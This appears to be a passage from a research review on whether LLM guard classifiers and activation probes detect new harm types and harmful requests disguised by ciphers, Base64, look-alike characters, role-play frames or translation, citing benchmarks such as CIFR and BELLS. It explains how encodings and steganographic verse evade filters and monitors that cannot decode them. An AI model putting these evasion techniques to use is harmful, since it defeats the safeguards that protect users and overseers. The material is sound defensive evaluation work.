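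A larger experiment, in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), tested detection of new kinds of attack rather than new types of harm. Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Two of these, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain plain harmful requests. Probes trained without one of the two caught 71.1% of its requests on average, while probes trained without either caught 44.6%. For the other attack families, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, leaving out the whole family instead of one dataset lowered the detection rate by a percentage point or less.

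The categories in this experiment are types of attack, not types of harm. AdvBench and HarmBench each cover many harms, and the jailbreak datasets that stayed in training probably covered many of the same ones in disguised requests. Removing AdvBench and HarmBench therefore took away plainly worded harmful requests more than it took away any type of harm. Fomin attributes the large drop to the similarity of the two datasets in activation space, which made training on either one good preparation for the other. A hold-out test on types of harm can likewise be easier when the training data includes a type similar to the one held out.

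### Unfamiliar moderation data: Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier from the activations they had studied. Latent Guard is a very simple probe that needs no training in the usual sense. The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each. At every layer l of the model, they averaged the harmful activations into one centre, μ_harm, and the harmless ones into another, μ_safe. A new prompt with activations h gets the score

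s = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harm) − cos(h, μ_safe)]

and Latent Guard flags it if s is above 0, which means that the prompt is closer to the harmful centre.

Latent Guard did well on sources close to those centres, even when the requests were disguised. It caught between 42% and 75% of harmful requests rewritten as persuasive appeals, depending on the chat model, while Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18%. It did much worse on two collections of moderation data from elsewhere. The table gives detection rates, in per cent, on five harm types from OpenAI's moderation test set. "Before" is the original Latent Guard, and "after" is a version whose harmful centre also included about 50 examples from the test set's domain.

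| Harm type | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2, before | Qwen2, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.4 | 21.5 | 94.1 | 82.3 | 94.9 |
| Hate | 74.7 | 39.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Self-harm | 72.5 | 50.9 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| Violence | 75.5 | 37.2 | 88.3 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Harassment | 51.3 | 34.2 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 89.5 |

Averaged over all eight harm types in the set, the Qwen2 version went from 33% to 91%, and a version built on Llama 3 went from 37% to 90%. There are several reasons to doubt that content shift was the main problem, so these gains may not mean that it is easy to fix.

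The test texts differ in form from the original 200 prompts, which were mostly instructions to a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues describe the texts in OpenAI's set as mostly unclear instructions, and the samples they print read like forum posts. The harm types were also not entirely new, because part of the harmful pool came from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of harm, though a sample of 100 would include very few examples of each. The added examples came from the test set itself, so they gave the classifier examples of the new style as well as the new harm. The researchers mention 50 texts of sexual content as an example, but it is unclear whether each harm type had its own 50. If the same 50 were used for every row, the improvement on self-harm could hardly have come from seeing examples of self-harm.

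The other difficulty is false positives. Because the researchers added examples only to the harmful centre, it could shift towards forum posts in general, and Latent Guard could start flagging harmless posts too. The results on OpenAI's set include no harmless texts that would reveal this.

The Llama 2 version seems to need no help, since its detection rates are around 80% or more from the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different harms more uniformly than newer models do. But on ToxicChat, where they report results for both toxic and harmless prompts, this version caught 72.7% of the toxic prompts and also flagged 64.7% of the harmless ones. The Qwen2 version caught 34.0% and flagged 19.9%. Some of Llama 2's apparent ability to generalise may just be a tendency to flag any unfamiliar text.

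### Benchmarks with many harm types

Another approach is to write a test that covers more harm types than most guard models do. Roblox, the games platform, published one with its guard model, Roblox Guard, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. The developers say the benchmark covers 23 categories, although their count of the examples lists 22 harm types and a "none" category. The harm types include familiar ones, such as hate speech, and ones specific to the platform, such as directing users to other sites or asking for donations. People at Roblox wrote the 2,872 test cases by trying to provoke a language model into breaking the rules, and policy experts labelled its responses.

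Most other guard models scored poorly. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 3.5 (out of 100), WildGuard 15.1 and ShieldGemma 55.5. GPT-4o, a generalist classifier, reached 66.3 and Roblox Guard 79.6. Since 892 of the cases are harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 47. The lowest-scoring models must therefore have missed nearly all of the content that Roblox forbids.

New harm types can't fully explain the gap, because more than half of the harmful cases involve hate speech, terrorism, self-harm, sexual content and other types that general guard models also cover. Roblox has many young users and sets stricter limits within these types. For example, it restricts romantic content that a policy for adults would allow. Part of the gap is therefore probably concept shift. The platform-specific types contribute little to the score, because eight of the 22 types have fewer than ten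 cases each, and intellectual property has only one.

Roblox Guard's score on its own benchmark doesn't measure content shift, because some of its training data was generated from the developers' policy document, which lists and defines all the harm types. A language model used the document to write prompts that might lead to violations, and other models wrote and labelled the responses. To measure how much this data contributed, the developers trained the same model on three public datasets alone. Its F1 dropped from 79.6 to 20.3 on their benchmark, from 70.3 to 49.2 on OpenAI's moderation set, and by less than three points on the ordinary prompts in Aegis. The 20.3 is a better indication of how well training on public data prepares a guard model for a new platform.

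Two other ablations, or tests with one component removed, had little effect on the Roblox benchmark. The F1 was 82.3 without written reasoning in the training examples, and 80.7 when the developers stopped varying the order of the reasoning, label and category. Both scores were slightly higher than the full model's. The developers credit the varied instructions with helping the model generalise to new taxonomies, and they did see benefits on some other test sets. But on the Roblox benchmark, which has the most unusual harm types, the improvement came from training data about those types.

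In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison across harm types. They collected more than 150 policy documents from social media companies, employers, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted over 400 risk categories. They used language models to write more than 100,000 examples, both harmful ones and harmless ones on the same topics, then tested 19 guard models and moderation services.

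Scores varied widely by category. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the systems was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Some models varied even more. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on practices restricted by the EU's AI Act. Kang and colleagues take this variation as a sign that developers have neglected some risks.

Their comparison of four generations of Llama Guard fits that explanation. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose the most, from 4.5 to 69.2. The score for hate speech, which earlier versions already detected well, peaked at 77.7 in the third version and fell to 73.4 in the fourth, so broader coverage may have slightly reduced accuracy on a familiar harm. But Meta also changed the underlying language model between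 versions, and no one outside the company can separate the effect of that change from the effect of new training examples.

These figures don't include the score that the same model would reach after training on the weak category, which is the first term of the cost formula. Identity misrepresentation might be hard to detect because guard models were trained on few examples of it, because the models' policies don't mention it, or because a false identity is difficult to recognise from the text alone.

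Similar scores across categories can also mislead. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, had an F1 between 46 and 52 in every domain, and Kang and colleagues point out that its average is higher than that of the eight-billion-parameter version. But its F1 and recall together imply a precision of about 50%, which is no better than flagging texts at random, because about half the examples in the test are harmful.

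### Adding a harm type by describing it

Roblox turned its policy into training examples. An operator can skip that step if the classifier reads the policy itself, an approach known as policy-conditioned classification. For the parrot question, it works like this:

1. The operator writes a description of the new harm type, such as "Trade in protected animals: do not help anyone buy or sell them. Questions about their care or conservation are allowed."
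2. The software puts the description into a prompt with the rest of the policy, the text to check, and instructions on how to answer.
3. The model reads everything together and compares the text with the rules. It has to work out that the parrot is a protected animal and that the user wants to sell it.
4. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the name of the rule or an explanation.

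The model's weights stay the same throughout. The description supplies the rule, and the model's earlier training supplies the facts about parrots.

In an early test in 2023, Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, replacing the classifier's list of harm types with the dataset's own. The new list improved Llama Guard's score slightly, and adding a few examples to the prompt improved it further.

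Zheng and colleagues trained their guard model, RSafe, to reason about the stated harm types before giving a verdict. They started from a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used about 10,000 public examples and a list of 18 harm types. For each example the model writes several answers, each with its reasoning. An answer earns the reward

ρ = α × (1 if the format is right) + (1 − α) × (1 if the verdict is also right)

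Training then makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. If α is 0.1 and three of four well-formatted answers have the right verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.775, so training reinforces the three correct answers and discourages the fourth. Nobody labels the reasoning, so the model can learn any reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

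The test was WildGuardTest, a dataset that RSafe's training data did not include. It has its own list of harm types and contains both plain and adversarial prompts. The researchers ran RSafe once with its usual 18 types and once with the test set's own list. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Classifier | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.163 | 0.069 | 0.120 |
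| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.595 | 0.314 | 0.482 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.872 | 0.609 | 0.772 |
| RSafe, usual harm types | 0.845 | 0.668 | 0.772 |
| RSafe, the test set's harm types | 0.899 | 0.717 | 0.823 |

Zheng and colleagues present the overall result as evidence that RSafe generalises to new harm types and new attacks. That result combines the two, so the plain prompts are a better measure of content shift. With its usual list, RSafe did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 on the plain prompts, and its overall advantage came from the adversarial ones. Giving it the right list added 0.054 on plain prompts and 0.049 on adversarial ones. Since the model and the texts were the same in both runs, this is good evidence that the description helps. The researchers report no run in which Llama Guard received the new list, so the results don't show that RSafe uses descriptions better than its rivals do.

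It is also unclear how many of the harm types were new to RSafe. Its 18 types came from widely used benchmarks, so many of WildGuardTest's types probably closely matched one of them, and the results are not broken down by type. If most types were familiar, the gain on a really new type could have been much larger than the average of 0.05.

Companies now offer this approach as a product. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, reads a policy written by the developer and reasons about it before answering. In OpenAI's internal tests, both versions applied several policies at once more accurately than its GPT-5 reasoning model. Writing a description is quicker than collecting examples, but OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better on complex risks.

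A model might also give the right verdict without using the description, because the text looks harmful. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses a test that can detect this. The guard model answers a question about one harm type at a time. Each test pair has one text that belongs to that type and one that belongs only to a closely related type. For example, the question might be about trade in protected animals, with one text about selling a parrot and another about poaching one. A model that flags anything suspicious gets the second text wrong. The 90 harm types in the test differ from those in training in name, scope and level of detail, but they cover similar subjects. The test therefore shows whether a model can follow an unfamiliar definition, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar subject.

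### Does a described harm type still count as unseen?

One objection to policy-conditioned tests is that the prompt tells the classifier what to detect. If the prompt contains the sentence "do not help anyone buy or sell protected animals", the classifier only has to apply that rule and no longer has to generalise from fraud to wildlife trafficking. A high score would then measure how well the classifier applies a written rule, and comparing it with the score of a classifier that had no description would be unfair.

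In practice, operators would give the classifier their written rules. A company that bans parrot sales would have no reason to hide its written rule from a classifier that can read it. Without a rule that covers parrot sales, allowing a question about them might not be a mistake.

Both positions make sense because they concern different stages of a new harm. At first, nobody at the company has noticed it, and the classifier must rely on what it can infer from other harm types and broad rules. Once someone notices, they can add a description within minutes, but labelled examples take longer. A test can imitate these stages by giving the classifier no information about the harm, then a description, then a description with examples. Zheng and colleagues cover the first two stages. Zhao and colleagues cover the first and a version of the third. The two studies use different classifiers and datasets,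 so their gains can't be compared directly.

The quality of the description also matters. RSafe received the list that WildGuardTest's creators had used to organise the test. That list fits the test data better than most operators' first attempts at a description would. A fairer trial would have someone write the description from the policy, without seeing any test examples.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that users must be able to name the harm they want to block. At Sangfor, for example, nobody knew the guard model needed a rule about gambling until a bank complained, so a policy-conditioned classifier would have had no such rule to apply before then.

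## How well do classifiers detect known harm in an encoded or rewritten form?

Published detection rates for encoded requests range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation depends on whether the classifier, or the model whose activations it uses, can decode the text. Some of the highest rates are hard to interpret because every encoded text in those tests was harmful, so a classifier could have done as well by flagging anything that looked encoded.

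### How an encoding hides a familiar request

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so the harmless request "bake bread" becomes "onxr oernq". Base64 writes any computer data in 64 common characters and turns "bake bread" into "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==". Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the original exactly, so the request stays the same.

A language model receives text as tokens, and common words such as "bake" and "bread" usually have tokens of their own. In the training data, these tokens often appear near "oven" and "flour". The ROT13 cipher turns "bake bread" into "onxr oernq", which splits into short fragments that lack those associations. A fraud request written in cipher likewise no longer contains the words that signal fraud.

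ROT13 always turns "bread" into "oernq", so a classifier could learn "oernq" as if it were a foreign word for bread. Base64 converts characters in groups of three, so the encoding of a word depends on where in a group the word starts. On its own, "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=", which looks nothing like the end of the longer string above. To recognise "bread" in Base64, a classifier has to learn several spellings of it or learn to decode.

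A classifier that can do neither can only judge the text by how it looks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found something similar in chat models, which also have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones when deciding what to refuse. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each once in plain text and once with its letters replaced by look-alike characters. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

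| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama 3.1 refused harmful and harmless look-alike text at the same rate, although all four models could decode at least 88% of it. Mistral also refused everything written in a bold mathematical alphabet, but it could not decode that text at all. So a model may treat all encoded text alike because it can't read it, or because it reacts to the appearance of text it could have read.

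Part of this apparent effect comes from the template around the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues put encoded requests in a template that mentioned the encoding and asked the model to work with it, then tried the same template around plain text. The template caused the loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests in two of the four models, and the encoded characters caused it in a third. A test that compares plain requests with encoded ones in a template therefore measures the combined effect of the encoding and the template.

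### Misspellings

Small spelling changes led classifiers to mislabel hateful text long before guard models existed. *HateCheck*, a 2021 suite of hate speech tests, has 3,728 cases in 29 groups, several of which contain hateful sentences with altered spelling. One group has 133 cases with two neighbouring letters swapped, as in "braed" for "bread". The four classifiers in the study labelled 69.9%, 58.6%, 88.7% and 11.3% of these cases correctly.

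The classifier that scored 11.3% on the misspellings may rarely flag anything, however it is spelled. It correctly passed all 65 sentences in a group that were rude but not hateful, such as "You make me sick". The classifier that scored 69.9% on the misspellings passed only 27.7% of the rude sentences, so it may flag more of everything.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten other languages and rewrote the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, because many English misspellings have no counterpart in other scripts. Today's language models handle ordinary typing errors far better than these older classifiers did. Misspelling is a much milder form shift than a cipher because it leaves most letters in place.

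### When the protected model can read more than the classifier

Operators run input filters on every message, so they prefer small ones. The chatbot behind the filter is usually much larger and can often understand encoded requests that the filter can't distinguish from noise. This difference in ability is called the capability gap.

Youstra and colleagues measured how a model's ability to work in a cipher grows with its size. They taught four models the same letter-substitution cipher and tested them on school science questions in plain English and in the cipher. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

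| Model | Plain English | In the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 96.3 | 70 |

The questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so the smallest model scored roughly at chance. That model is about as large as guard models usually get. An eight-billion-parameter guard model in front of GPT-4 would have been at a serious disadvantage with this cipher, even if someone had taught it the cipher too. These are all old models, and newer chatbots can presumably read more ciphers. If guard models stay small to keep costs down, the gap between the ciphers they can read and those chatbots can read could grow.

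None of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could read Base64, a common encoding. Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) that got past commercial prompt filters with encodings the filters could not decode.

An operator can narrow the gap with a larger classifier, which costs more per message. An output filter helps if the chatbot answers in plain English, but a user who gets the chatbot to read a cipher may also get it to reply in one. A probe avoids the problem because it has access to whatever the chatbot extracted from the text.

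### Rewrites that keep ordinary words

A role-play frame can leave the request intact and in familiar words: "You are a baker in a play. In your next line, explain to the apprentice how to bake bread." Any classifier can read this, so there is no capability gap like the one a cipher creates. The difficulty is judging which part of the text matters. If most of the stories in the training data were harmless, the classifier treats the theatrical setting as evidence of harmlessness, and the setting may take up more of the text than the request does.

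*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of ways to disguise requests, distinguishes surface obfuscation, such as misspelling, from semantic rewriting, which rephrases a request but keeps its intent. It groups both as techniques that take a request outside the distribution a filter was built for. It is better to measure a classifier's performance on each separately, because it can do very well on one and fail completely on the other.

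*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast filter that decodes Base64 before classifying. The filter caught all of the Base64 requests it was tested on but, at the same threshold, none of 60 requests that had been restructured inside harmless-looking templates in ordinary words. It could catch these only after the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which they note risks flagging more harmless prompts. The test is small and the result extreme, but much larger guard models also have trouble with rewrites. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasive appeals in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

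Translation replaces all the words, as a cipher does, but language models have usually learned the other language already. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a probe only on English conversations and another on the same number of conversations in many languages. Their AUROCs on non-English test data were 0.9966 and 0.9974, so the missing languages made almost no difference. In contrast, early English-trained versions of HaloGuard, a guard model described below, missed many more harmful requests in translation than in English. The likely reason is that HaloGuard's 46 languages include some, such as Yoruba and Amharic, that its small underlying model probably saw little of in training. The smaller version of HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, while the model that He and colleagues probed has 8 billion.

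### CIFR: ciphers kept for testing

CIFR, a benchmark by Youstra and colleagues for misuse of fine-tuning services, tests whether a defence can detect harmful requests in a customer's secret cipher without flagging customers who fine-tune for ordinary reasons. It therefore includes benign models fine-tuned on general questions and answers, on protein research, or on the answers of a stronger model. CIFR measures the false-positive rate on harmless prompts to these models.

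The researchers compared four monitors:

- a probe on the last token's activations in a middle layer of the fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B;
- a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, with a prompt asking it to look for harmful content;
- the fine-tuned model itself, with a similar prompt;
- OpenAI's moderation API, an ordinary content classifier.

The probe's training data covered four ciphers: two letter substitutions with different alphabets, one that replaced characters with numbers, and one that hid the message in innocent-looking verse. The test used three held-out ciphers: a substitution with a third alphabet, a different way of hiding a message in verse, and a cipher based on grid coordinates. Only the grid cipher came from a family absent from training. Even that cipher may not have been very unfamiliar, since Youstra and colleagues describe it as a simple substitution cipher, like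 three of the four in the training set.

The results below are percentages. "Lowest" is the detection rate on whichever attack the monitor handled worst.

| Monitor | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.8 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 0.5 |
| Probe, threshold 0.8 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Prompted Claude | 95.1 | 45.8 | 2.6 |
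| Fine-tuned model checking itself | 93.6 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| Moderation API | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

At the middle threshold, the probe has the highest detection rate of any monitor, and only the moderation API, which hardly flags anything, has fewer false positives. The probe caught 99.5% on the unseen grid cipher. In a separate breakdown by cipher, the probe's minimum is slightly lower than in the first set of figures, at 96.8% on the unseen substitution alphabet, while the self-checking model's minimum is much higher than before, at 87.4%. The two sets of figures were evidently calculated differently, but the probe leads in both.

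Claude's results depended on what the ciphertext looked like. It caught 100% of the requests in all five ciphers that produce obvious gibberish or strings of numbers, but 45.8% and 80.7% in the two that produce verse. Claude had been instructed to look out for encoded messages and to answer "unsafe" if in doubt, so it could flag the gibberish and numbers without decoding them, but it had no reason to doubt the verse.

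The moderation API caught essentially nothing in any cipher, as expected of a classifier that can't decode text and isn't instructed to treat gibberish as suspicious. Some of its weakness is unrelated to ciphers, since it was also only about 70% accurate on most of the benign fine-tunes, where the harmful test prompts were in plain English. It had so few false positives that most of those errors must have been misses.

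### What the CIFR probe may have learned

Youstra and colleagues deliberately did not define harmless use of a cipher. Every ciphered prompt in the probe's training and test data is harmful, so a probe that had learned only to recognise ciphers would score 100% on the cipher tests and raise no false alarms on the benign fine-tunes.

One of their experiments fits both explanations equally well. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers. Adding one cipher to the training data greatly improved its accuracy, and adding more raised it above 99%. They conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. But the probe would also have learned from the first ciphered examples that ciphered text is always harmful, and that would transfer to new ciphers too.

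There is some evidence that the probe responds to harmful content and not just to strange-looking text. Protein sequences are long runs of apparently random capital letters, and the probe had an accuracy of 99.9% on a protein task that it had not been trained on, so it clearly doesn't flag all strange-looking text. However, its training data included other protein prompts labelled harmless, so it had been trained to treat such sequences as harmless. Settling the question would require encoding harmless requests, such as "bake bread", with the same ciphers and checking whether the probe flags them.

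After fitting a probe, Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction it had used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 or so directions each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The researchers infer that harm occupies many dimensions, but the same doubt applies here, because ciphered text differs from plain text in many ways and a classifier could find many directions that separate the two.

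Two other features limit how far CIFR's results apply to classifiers in general. The harmful test requests all come from one standard set, AdvBench, so CIFR tests form shift but not new types of harm. The probe also works on a model that has been taught the cipher. That is realistic for the company in this scenario, since an attacker must teach the model a cipher in order to use it. But a separate guard model would not have been taught the cipher, so the probe's 99% shouldn't be read as an estimate of how well a guard model would do.

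### Probes with and without a model that reads the cipher

He et al. ran an experiment that avoids the main ambiguity in CIFR. Their probe was designed for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where older probes tend to react to single alarming words. It scores each token, averages the scores over stretches of 16 tokens, and averages the eight highest-scoring stretches. A novelist who names one disease is less likely to trigger it, because the evidence has to appear in several places. Training also penalizes isolated spikes in the scores of harmless conversations.

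For the cipher test, they took probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B and gave them conversations in five ciphers that change individual characters. They tried each cipher on the original model, which didn't know it, and on a copy with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained to read it. The adapter's training data consisted of ordinary chatbot conversations in the cipher, along with explanations of how the cipher works. They did not retrain the probes. The AUROCs of the segment-level probe were:

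| Kind of cipher | Original model | Model that has learned the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced by numbers | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| None (plain text) | 0.999 | – |

The probe had not been trained on these ciphers, so it could not have learned to associate them with harm. Recognising the cipher would not have helped either, because it apparently covered harmful and harmless conversations alike. The jump from about 0.6 to about 0.98 must therefore come from the model's new ability to read the ciphers. This is better evidence than CIFR's that a probe can recognise a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, provided that the underlying model can read that form.

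The design of the probe hardly mattered here. He and colleagues also tested three simpler probes, which all scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on the original model and between 0.96 and 0.99 on the adapted ones.

Of every 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, the probe misranked about 1 on plain text (AUROC 0.999) and between 11 and 29 on ciphered text (AUROC about 0.98). An operator would use a threshold chosen on plain text. If harmful and harmless conversations both score lower when ciphered, the detection rate at that threshold could drop a lot while the AUROC stays high. The paper does not cover attackers who adapt to the probe.

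The two studies seem to disagree about how well Llama 3.1 8B can read a substitution cipher it has been taught. In Youstra and colleagues' tests, it scored no better than chance on science questions in the cipher. In He and colleagues' tests, which used the same kind of cipher, a probe on the model detected harm almost perfectly. He and colleagues used a larger adapter and may have taught the cipher better. The tasks may also explain the difference, since it is easier to tell what a conversation is about than to answer a science question. If the second explanation is right, a probe may work well on a model before the model is capable enough to give dangerous answers in the cipher.

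### Decoding the text before classifying it

One remedy is to use software that looks for signs of a known encoding, decodes the text, and passes the result to the classifier. Normalisation can undo milder disguises by replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters or removing stray punctuation.

Decoding a prompt before classifying it works very well when the filter recognises the encoding. Ahmed and colleagues' filter represents each prompt with a text encoder of only 33 million parameters, which is too small to interpret Base64. Adding a decoding step raised the share of Base64 requests it caught from 7% to 100%, and the step took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

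The 100% result doesn't show how well the system handles other encodings, though. In terms of the model x = t(s), the decoder removes t and the classifier receives the base request s, so the classifier faces no form shift. For the system as a whole, the encodings on the decoder's list count as familiar, like the transformations in the training data. A fair test on unfamiliar forms would have to use encodings that aren't on the list, which the decoder doesn't decode.

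It can also be hard to tell whether a text is encoded. The rule that Ahmed and colleagues publish matches any four consecutive characters that are valid in Base64. Nearly every English sentence contains a match, such as the word "bake", which decodes to three bytes of nonsense. Their software presumably makes further checks, but any such rule involves a trade-off between missing short encoded passages and mangling ordinary text. Normalisation has the same problem, since converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters would catch some disguised English but damage ordinary Russian.

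No fixed rule can undo a role-play frame or a persuasive appeal. A language model could try to restate the request plainly before classification, but it would have to identify the underlying request despite the framing, which is the same difficulty the classifier had.

### Training on transformed examples

The other remedy is to encode and rewrite some of the training data. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 Base64 texts to the training set and all of them are harmful. The classifier can then label them all correctly by learning that Base64 means harmful, which is much easier than learning to decode it. It will therefore flag "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==", which is Base64 for "bake bread". If half of the 1,000 texts are harmless, that rule is wrong for half of them, and the classifier can only improve by using the content.

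*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an open guard model from Astroware AI, describes using this method on a large scale. The developers used written policies with 2,940 subcategories to generate harmful requests and harmless counterparts on the same topics, then applied the same disguises to both. A language model wrote some of the disguises, such as role-play frames and claims of authority. Fixed programs produced others, such as encodings, look-alike characters and unusual formatting. Among the source examples, 210,396 had a disguise made by a program, 74,419 had one written by a model, and 25,558 had both.

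For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so it learned to associate non-Latin script itself with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. After that, the developers translated the harmless counterparts as well.

The finished data still aren't balanced. In the report's breakdown, 45.4% of the English examples are harmful, compared with only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean examples combined, although the report describes harmful and harmless examples as roughly equal in number within each language. A classifier could now learn the opposite lesson, that text in these three languages is more likely to be safe. The released dataset doesn't record which examples were encoded, so nobody can use it to check the balance for encodings.

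Checking the transformed examples is difficult too. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to verify that each example matched its policy, but the model skipped encoded examples because it couldn't decode them. This matters little, because a fixed encoding doesn't change the request and the plain version can be checked instead. Translations do need checking, but the model was sometimes unreliable at it. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic and some other languages.

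Balanced data remove a misleading cue but don't enable a small model to decode. A classifier trained on balanced ROT13 data might learn that "oernq" means "bread", which wouldn't help it with a different substitution cipher. HaloGuard's developers say they want to keep common obfuscations within the training distribution, not to teach "arbitrary decoding". The smaller HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) on seven public benchmarks, higher than every other open guard model in its comparison, but these benchmarks mix many kinds of prompt, so the average doesn't show how well it classifies encoded ones.

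General safety training doesn't remove the weakness on encoded text either, at least in chat models. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three successive stages of a published training recipe, measuring the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. This difference grew from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded text, so it was still about 0.35 lower on encoded text.

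## Does weakness on one kind of shift predict weakness on the other?

The few studies that tested the same classifiers on both kinds of shift give little support for predicting performance on one from performance on the other. Very weak classifiers tend to do badly on everything, but the better ones rank differently on the two kinds of test. In the clearest case, a guard model missed more than half of the requests about an unfamiliar harm, yet flagged two thirds of the harmless requests in an unfamiliar form.

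### BELLS: plain questions and known jailbreaks

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The plain prompts cover 11 types of harm and range from harmless to borderline to harmful. Some disguises change the characters (for example, by encoding them), some use story-like templates, and some are prompts that an attacking language model refined over many attempts. The researchers tested five specialised products and six general-purpose language models.

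The column headings "Detection Rate" and "Adversarial Detection Rate" seem to be the wrong way round in the paper's main table. "Adversarial" should refer to disguised prompts, but the averages in a second table, which lists detection rates on plain prompts by harm type, mostly match the "adversarial" column. For example, Lakera Guard averages 66.5% over the 11 harm types in the second table, and the main table gives it 66.5% under "Adversarial Detection Rate" and 77.8% under "Detection Rate". The paper's text also describes some products as close to zero on plain harmful questions, which is true only if the headings are swapped. The table below swaps them.

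| System | Type | Plain harmful prompts caught (%) | Disguised harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Generalist | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 | Generalist | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2 | 79.5 |
| Grok 2 | Generalist | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generalist | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generalist | 78.6 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Generalist | 76.4 | 60.5 |
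| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5 | 77.8 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6 | 54.9 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9 | 54.5 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2 | 79.9 |

Across all 11 systems, the rank correlation between results on plain requests and results on disguised ones is only about 0.4 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For example, LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests and almost no plain ones, while Mistral Large caught more plain requests than any other system but did poorly on disguised ones.

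The figures near zero are less surprising given the products' purpose. Waibl and colleagues class LLM Guard and the newer Prompt Guard models as dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a model. Such a detector looks for attempts to get around a model's rules. A plain harmful question contains no such attempt, so not flagging one isn't a failure to generalise to new types of harm.

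These detectors also had trouble with inputs disguised in unfamiliar ways. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings such as Base64. They conclude that the products match patterns from known attacks. The generalists, by contrast, were strong on story-like templates and weaker on prompts refined by an attacking model.

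The generalists were good at detecting disguised requests, but not at detecting every type of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest detection rate on disguised prompts, but it caught only 20% of plain prompts in the "expert advice" category. GPT-4 caught 30% and DeepSeek V3 3.3%, while Llama Guard 4, a guard model that did worse than the generalists overall, caught 46.7%. Some of these misses may be disagreements about policy, since a model asked only whether a prompt is harmful may classify a request for expert advice as harmless.

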